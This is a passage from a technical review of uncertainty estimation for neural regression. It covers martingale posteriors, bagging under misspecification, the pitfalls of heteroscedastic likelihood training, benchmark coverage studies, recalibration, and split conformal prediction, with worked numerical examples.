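But α depends only on the number of observations and input variables, not on how much data there is near x. If we ignore a small amount of smoothing in the update, the method assigns the same share of the predictive variance to uncertainty about the mean at every x. By the paper's formula for α, this share is about 7% with 200 observations and one input variable, and about 89% with ten. (These percentages are a new calculation, not the paper's.) The network can still give wider forecasts far from the data, and the intervals for the mean will widen in proportion. But the intervals don't show whether a forecast is wide because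 of noise or a lack of data, so they are a poor basis for deciding where to collect more.

### One set of forecasts, several posteriors

Nagler and Rügamer treat each input separately, which does not determine how the uncertain means at different inputs vary together. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, demonstrate the problem with a TabPFN forecast from 50 observations. They construct three posteriors over functions that all agree with the same single-input predictives. The function values vary independently from input to input in the first, the whole curve moves up and down in the second, and the curves vary smoothly in the third.

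The choice matters for any quantity that combines predictions for several inputs. An average treatment effect, for example, is how much better or worse off people would be on average if everyone received a treatment than if nobody did. Suppose we average the estimated effects for 100 people, each with an epistemic variance of 1. The standard deviation of the average is 1 if the errors are perfectly correlated and 0.1 if they are independent.

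This is consistent with Doob's theorem, which starts from a rule for forecasting every future outcome given all the earlier ones, including outcomes at other inputs. A set of single-input predictives contains only the first forecasts in that sequence. Choosing an update formula for the later forecasts also means choosing the posterior.

Melnychuk and colleagues extended the update to link different inputs. They also found that the simulated datasets used to train these networks can introduce a separate bias by favoring cases where treated and untreated people are similar to begin with. More real data does not necessarily correct this bias. Adding a standard correction term from causal statistics to each posterior draw made the intervals match those of an efficient classical estimator in large samples.

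### Wrong forecasts and bagging

The accuracy of predictive resampling is limited by the accuracy of its forecasts. In the earlier example, the model assumes a noise standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 2, so the simulated observations vary too little. The martingale posterior for the mean therefore has variance 1/n, the same as the Bayesian posterior, while the average of the real data has variance 4/n. As a result, the 95% intervals contain the true mean only 67% of the time.

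As a remedy, Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026) propose in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* to start each simulation from a bootstrap resample instead of the real data. Each resample consists of n observations drawn from the data with replacement. In the example, the resample means have a variance of about 4/n, and the simulation adds 1/n. The total of 5/n gives 95% intervals that contain the true mean 97% of the time. If the assumed noise is right, however, resampling doubles the variance and makes the intervals 41% wider than necessary.

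Another test used a linear regression with 250 observations and 200 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero. The model assumed constant noise. The table shows results for 95% intervals for those 50 coefficients, with and without bagging. The starting estimate was computed using either ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients, or a spike-and-slab prior, which pushes many of them close to zero.

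| True noise | Starting estimate | Coverage, without / with bagging | Average width, without / with bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Ridge | 90.5% / 91.4% | 0.72 / 2.77 |
| Constant | Spike-and-slab | 83.5% / 92.7% | 0.35 / 0.63 |
| Uneven | Ridge | 78.5% / 92.4% | 0.72 / 2.84 |
| Uneven | Spike-and-slab | 70.2% / 94.7% | 0.36 / 0.90 |

Wang, Fong and Frazier conclude that even mild misspecification can spoil calibration. The misspecification here was not all that mild, since the noise variance was five times as large for about a third of the observations, but the model had the right regression line and was wrong only about the noise. Exact Bayesian inference did no better, covering 78.7% with the ridge prior.

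Bagging brings the coverage close to 95% when the noise is uneven, but with ridge regression it also makes the intervals almost four times as wide. With constant noise, the same widening raises the coverage by only one percentage point. The intervals probably widen because a bootstrap resample of 250 observations contains only about 158 distinct ones, fewer than the 200 coefficients, so the starting estimates vary greatly. Networks with more weights than observations could have the same problem.

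Bagging a martingale posterior needs much less computation than bagging a Bayesian one, because each resample requires only a new starting estimate instead of a new MCMC run. With the spike-and-slab prior, 50 resamples took 28 seconds, compared with 23 minutes for the Bayesian posterior. For a neural network, each new starting estimate would require another training run, while a prior-data fitted network would only need to process another dataset. In either case, bagging widens the intervals without moving their center. If the forecasts lead to the wrong value even with unlimited data, the bagged intervals will eventually exclude the true value.

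## Coverage and calibration in neural regression

Prediction intervals can contain too few outcomes because the noise variance is too low, the epistemic variance is too low, or the predicted mean is wrong. Coverage on a test set combines all these errors, and they can cancel.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose the noise variance is 1 everywhere. At 80% of the inputs, data are plentiful and the epistemic variance is close to zero, so the correct predictive standard deviation is 1. At the other 20%, data are sparse and the epistemic variance is 8, so the correct standard deviation is 3. The table compares the correct forecast with two normal forecasts that leave out the epistemic variance, one with a noise variance of 2.08 and one with the correct noise variance.

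| Forecast | Coverage of 90% intervals, plentiful data | Sparse data | Overall | Average width | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% | 90% | 4.61 | 1.64 | 0.79 |
| Too much noise, no epistemic variance | 98% | 57% | 90% | 4.74 | 1.91 | 0.84 |
| Correct noise, no epistemic variance | 90% | 42% | 80% | 3.29 | 2.22 | 0.84 |

The forecast with too much noise has the right overall coverage and nearly the right average width, but its intervals are 44% too wide where data are plentiful and less than half the correct width where data are sparse. Overall coverage does not distinguish this forecast from the correct one, and the CRPS hardly distinguishes it from the forecast that covers only 80%. The log score clearly separates all three.

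The noise estimate can be wrong in the same way. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) gives an example in which the noise varies with the input but the model assumes a constant level that is right on average. The model's 68% intervals contained 65% of the outcomes, so the coverage test did not detect the error.

They also explain why one test set, however large, cannot check the epistemic part. Suppose the true function is a line through the origin, and a method gives perfect 95% confidence intervals for its slope. If the interval contains the true slope, the resulting band contains the true line at every input. Otherwise, it misses the line everywhere except the origin. A perfect method therefore scores either 100% or 0% on one dataset. To measure the 95% coverage, one has to simulate many training sets from a known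 function, as Sluijterman and colleagues recommend.

An error in the mean can look like noise. If the noise standard deviation is 1 and the predicted mean is off by 1, 95% intervals based on the correct noise level contain only 83% of the outcomes. A model that estimates its noise from these errors would estimate a variance of 2, which raises coverage to 96% but makes the intervals 41% wider than they would need to be with a correct mean.

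### Why the usual likelihood can fit the mean badly

When a network predicts both a mean μ(x) and a noise variance σ²(x), the usual way to train it is to minimize the negative log-likelihood, which up to a constant is

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))²/2σ²(x).

The derivative with respect to the mean is (μ(x) − y)/σ²(x), so a point has less influence on the mean if the network predicts more noise there. This is sensible if the point really is noisy. But early in training, the network also predicts a high variance wherever it has not yet learned the function.

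*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) demonstrated this on a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and a noise standard deviation of only 0.01. Training on the squared error fitted the curve in 100,000 updates, while training on the likelihood still missed part of it after 10 million.

The network first learned roughly the best straight line and set the variance to match the errors. This state is fairly stable because errors above and below the line balance. The network then began to fit the curve from one end, and the predicted variance shrank there. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.01 in the fitted part and 0.3 elsewhere, an error of a given size has 900 times as much influence in the fitted part. The rest of the curve therefore has almost no effect on training, and the network continues to model it as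 noise.

Seitzer and colleagues propose β-NLL, which multiplies each point's loss by σ²(x) to the power β and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting β = 0 gives the usual likelihood, and β = 1 trains the mean as squared error would. They recommend starting with β = 0.5, which reduces the ratio from 900 to 30. On the task of predicting how an object moves when an agent acts on it, this cut the root mean squared error from 0.019 to 0.006. Training with the usual likelihood on such data had practically ignored the points where something physically interesting happened.

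The results on standard datasets are less clear. The table gives root mean squared errors and log scores, and lower is better for both.

| Training loss | Concrete: error | Log score | Energy: error | Log score | Yacht: error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual likelihood | 6.08 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 3.22 | 1.22 | 2.86 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 5.61 | 3.29 | 1.12 | 2.41 | 2.35 | 2.47 |
| Student t likelihood | 5.82 | 3.07 | 2.26 | 2.46 | 1.34 | 1.23 |
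| Squared error | 4.96 | – | 0.92 | – | 0.78 | – |

β-NLL halved the error on the energy data but nearly doubled it on the yacht data. Plain squared error was best, or statistically tied for best, on all 12 datasets, so learning the variance usually cost some accuracy. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) likewise reports a dataset on which a network that predicts only a number beat every network that predicts a distribution. For the log score, the Student t likelihood was best or tied on 10 datasets, compared with 5 for β-NLL. Seitzer and colleagues suggest that allowing for uncertainty about the variance helps when the variance estimate is wrong.

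### Fixes since 2022

One later approach has the network output μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead of the mean and variance. According to *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), this makes training more stable but can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise. *CAAL* (2026) describes another approach, the "faithful" loss, which trains the mean on the squared error and prevents the variance from influencing the features the two outputs share.

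The network also estimates its noise from errors on its own training data, a problem that changing the loss does not solve. In the earlier linear regression with 50 coefficients and 100 observations, the squared training errors average half the noise variance, while the squared errors on new outcomes at the same inputs average 1.5 times the noise variance. Nominal 95% intervals would therefore contain only about 74% of new outcomes. Averaging over the coefficients and the noise level with flat priors corrects this, but few approximations for networks compute that average exactly.

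A flexible network can fit every training point, and maximizing the likelihood then drives the predicted variance toward zero. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) found that β-NLL and a loss like the faithful one both remained overconfident for this reason. In that test, β-NLL closed less than a tenth of the log-likelihood gap to a method that estimates the variance from errors on data not used to train the mean.

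Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, go further and train the network to predict only the mean, then fix it and fit a simple variance model on held-out data. The features that predict the mean may lack information about the variance. For example, if the mean depends only on one input and the noise only on another, the last layer can discard the second input. They therefore fit a variance model to each layer and average the forecasts. For the internal energy of small molecules, this gave a log score of −3.46 (lower is better), against −2.86 for β-NLL and −2.32 for the faithful loss. For the molecules' polarizability, β-NLL did better, scoring −1.40 against −1.04 for their method.

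Jordahn and colleagues also report that they mostly did not see the optimization problem from the sine example. Many existing losses worked well if they trained until the mean converged and then corrected the variance using held-out data. Estimating variance from training errors may therefore be the bigger problem in practice.

Both problems remain whether one approximates the weight posterior or the posterior predictive. The Laplace approximation and SSLA start from one fitted network, and a deep ensemble combines several, so all three are affected when part of the curve is fitted as noise. A prior-data fitted network is not fitted to the dataset, but its noise estimates depend on the kinds of noise in its simulator.

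### Benchmarks that disagree

In *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, Staber and Da Veiga (2022) ran the kind of simulation that Sluijterman and colleagues recommend. They drew 500 training sets for each of four known functions and compared 14 algorithms, most of them at ten step sizes. The table shows results for one function, with a target coverage of 95%. R² is the share of the variance in the test outcomes that the predicted mean explains.

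| Method | Coverage at the best-covering setting | R² there | Coverage at the most accurate setting | R² there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 95% | 0.99 | 88% | 0.99 |
| Langevin sampler | 97% | 0.93 | 71% | 0.96 |
| Langevin sampler, rescaled gradients | 94% | 0.29 | 99% | 0.95 |
| Dropout (rate 0.1) | 83% | 0.98 | 83% | 0.98 |
| SWAG | 20% | 0.99 | 3% | 0.99 |

The Laplace approximation had an R² of 0.99 and 99% coverage. SWAG's mean was also accurate, but its coverage was only 3%, so an accurate mean does not indicate good intervals. The rescaled sampler had 94% coverage despite a very poor mean. SWAG's low coverage suggests that the intervals left out the noise, because including the known noise around such an accurate mean would give coverage of about 95% or more. If so, these figures mostly test the epistemic spread. When some test inputs lay outside the training range, most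 methods struggled to reach the target coverage.

Staber and Da Veiga also measured how far each approximation was from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Closeness in function space was associated with good coverage and accuracy, but closeness in weight space was not. This supports judging an approximation by its predictions, although the Monte Carlo reference run was short, with 300 retained draws.

Two more recent studies reach opposite conclusions about sampling. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted 500 noisy points from a one-dimensional curve with networks of up to 2,000 hidden units or six layers. For networks with one hidden layer, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predicted the mean better than mean-field variational inference, but its intervals for the curve were too narrow. For test points beyond the training range, its coverage fell almost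 to zero. Averaging ten variational fits from different starting points improved their uncertainty estimates and took less computation than one sampling run.

Sheinkman and Wade suspect that the chains failed to explore the posterior. Their prior may also be a cause. They give the noise level a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.001, but the simulated noise is N(0, 0.25). If 0.001 is a standard deviation, then by a rough calculation, the estimated noise would be less than a third of its true level, even with 500 observations. The exact posterior would then also be too narrow, so better sampling would not help.

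In *Bayesian Neural Networks for Nonlinear Regression* (Hosseini and Karimi, 2026), sampling has slightly better coverage than variational inference. With five inputs, 1,000 observations and 50 repetitions, the 95% intervals had coverage of 94% and 95% for two versions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 93% for variational inference. Sampling took seven to eight times as long. In a test with input-dependent noise, the intervals from a single network trained by maximum likelihood had 95% coverage and those from a variational Bayesian network had 97%, with almost the same average width. According to the text, the Bayesian network came closer to the target, but in the table the single network did.

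Kobialka and colleagues also found that sampling beat variational inference and the Laplace approximation on standard datasets. But for variational inference, they added only a small noise term to the spread of the predictions, so part of the difference may come from the noise model. The results of these studies probably differ more because of noise and priors than because of the general merits of sampling.

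Few benchmarks compare weight-based methods with direct approximations to the predictive. The simulation by Rodemann and colleagues does, but its test set was too small to separate SSLA from the best variational method. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* compares sampling-free methods with variational sampling, dropout and ensembles on 20 random splits of each dataset, and every network learns its own noise variance. The paper evaluates the methods by log score and root mean squared error, neither of which measures coverage directly.

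The choice of measure also matters on real data. *Ribbon* (2026) presents a method that adds uncertainty to a single trained network. On California house prices, deep ensembles had about the same coverage as this method but a somewhat worse CRPS. Dropout's coverage was slightly too high, but its CRPS was nearly as good as the new method's. In *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026), a Laplace network had a lower root mean squared error than the paper's own model but less reliable intervals.

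### One training run and 31 test points

Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, repeated training 50 times on fresh samples from six regression datasets, at nine sample sizes from 10 to 2,000. For single networks with a learned variance, the CRPS sometimes varied greatly between runs at intermediate sizes. With 500 observations of a robot arm, one run typically differed from the 50-run average by 40%, and only 14% of runs came within 10% of it. With that much variation, reducing the standard error to 5% would take about 65 runs.

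Deep ensembles had similar peaks, while dropout was much steadier. Mean-field variational inference was usually steady too, but it occasionally diverged on one dataset. Training for longer or restarting from several random weights helped only partly. β-NLL removed most of the instability on the three datasets where Zhan and colleagues tried it, and this improvement is better evidence for β-NLL than its mixed log scores. Zhan and colleagues also found that the CRPS detected such instability more reliably than coverage or the log score.

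Small test sets add another source of error. The usual benchmark holds out 10% of each dataset, which leaves 31 test points for the yacht data. If 28 of the 31 outcomes fall inside their 90% intervals, the measured coverage is 90.3%, but a 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from about 75% to 97%. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) recommends checking whether the target coverage lies within such an interval. A standard error of one percentage point requires about 900 test points. Repeating the split 20 times helps less than using 20 independent test sets would, because the splits reuse the same 308 data points.

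Checking coverage in part of the input space is even harder. In the example at the start of this section, about six of the 31 test points would come from the sparse region. With a true coverage of 57% there, at least five of the six would fall inside their intervals about one time in five.

Coverage also varies between training sets. Staber and Da Veiga describe a sampler whose coverage was often close to the target on a single training set but far from it when averaged over 500. Since one rarely has 500 real training sets, they suggest resampling the data.

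### Recalibrating on held-out data

One can correct many of these errors after training. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, describe post-hoc calibration as learning a function that turns a model's stated probabilities into better ones. For regression, the simplest version multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same factor. Suppose a network has the following errors on ten held-out points:

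| Absolute error | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ratio | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

A normal 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the prediction, so it contains only four of the ten outcomes. The squared ratios average 2.74, but would average about 1 if the standard deviations were correct. Multiplying the standard deviations by √2.74, or 1.66, gives the best log score on these points. The 80% intervals then extend 2.12 of the original standard deviations either side and contain eight outcomes.

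A more flexible version corrects each probability level separately. Since the original 80% intervals contained 40% of the outcomes, one would relabel them as 40% intervals and look for wider intervals to label 80%. This can also correct a wrong distribution shape, but it needs more than ten points. Neither version changes which inputs get the wider intervals.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces intervals with guaranteed average coverage and works with any model. The split version goes as follows for 80% intervals:

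1. Train the model on one part of the data and hold out the rest, here the ten points above.
2. Compute the absolute error on each held-out point and sort the errors.
3. Multiply the number of held-out points plus one by 0.8 and round up. This gives 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, or 9.
4. Take the ninth-smallest error, 2.1, and issue the prediction ± 2.1 for every new input.

The guarantee requires the held-out points and the new one to be exchangeable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking, and it is at most the ninth-smallest held-out error in nine of them, so the coverage is 9/11, or about 82%. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, although a bad model will have wide intervals.

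For 90% intervals, the half-width is the largest error, 3.0. For 95% intervals, it would be the eleventh-smallest error, but there are only ten errors, so only an infinitely wide interval has the guarantee. Finite 95% intervals need at least 19 held-out points.

The 82% is an average over possible held-out sets as well as new outcomes. For one particular set of ten held-out points, the true coverage typically differs from 82% by about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 held-out points and the same 80% target, the difference is typically about one percentage point.

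The guarantee does not apply to each input separately. In the example at the start of this section, conformal intervals from absolute errors would, with plenty of held-out data, be the same as those of the forecast with too much noise. They would cover 98% where data are plentiful and 57% where they are sparse. If half of the new inputs, instead of a fifth, came from the sparse region, overall coverage would fall to 78%, because the new points would no longer be exchangeable with the held-out ones. Without assumptions about how outcomes vary between inputs, no method can guarantee coverage at every input with finite intervals, because a new input has usually not appeared in the data.

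Sorting the ratios in the table instead of the absolute errors makes the intervals vary in width. The ninth-smallest ratio is 2.2, so the interval extends 2.2 predicted standard deviations on either side of the prediction. That is ±1.1 where the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 and ±3.3 where it predicts 1.5. The average coverage is still guaranteed to be at least 80%, even if the predicted standard deviations are badly wrong.

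### What a Bayesian predictive has to add

Conformal prediction can build intervals that contain 90% of all outcomes using an ordinary network and some held-out data. Someone who only wants this coverage needs neither the weight posterior nor the posterior predictive.

A Bayesian predictive can still make the intervals better. With ratios, multiplying all the predicted standard deviations by ten changes nothing, so only their pattern across inputs matters. In the opening example, the correct pattern reduces the average width by only 3%, but it makes the intervals 31% narrower where data are plentiful and about twice as wide where they are sparse, with 90% coverage in both regions. A fair benchmark would therefore apply the same conformal correction to every method, so that no method scores better just because another assumed the wrong noise level. It would then compare the widths and the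 coverage within groups of similar inputs.

Methods that need less computation can also learn the pattern. The held-out errors that Jordahn and colleagues use reflect epistemic uncertainty as well as noise. With 1,000 held-out points, about 200 would come from the sparse region, enough for a simple variance model to learn that errors there are three times as large. With 20 held-out points, only about four would come from that region. When data are scarce, holding some out also makes the model worse, whereas a Bayesian method can use all the data for the fit. In a regression with 10 coefficients, setting aside 20 of 50 observations raises the average epistemic variance from 20% of the noise variance to 33%.

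The case for a Bayesian predictive is therefore strongest for small datasets and for inputs unlike the training data. Outside the range of the data, there are no held-out errors to learn from and the conformal guarantee does not apply, so only the model's assumptions can widen the intervals. Whether they widen enough depends on the method and the prior. Even linearized Laplace was far too confident in the gaps in the naval data.
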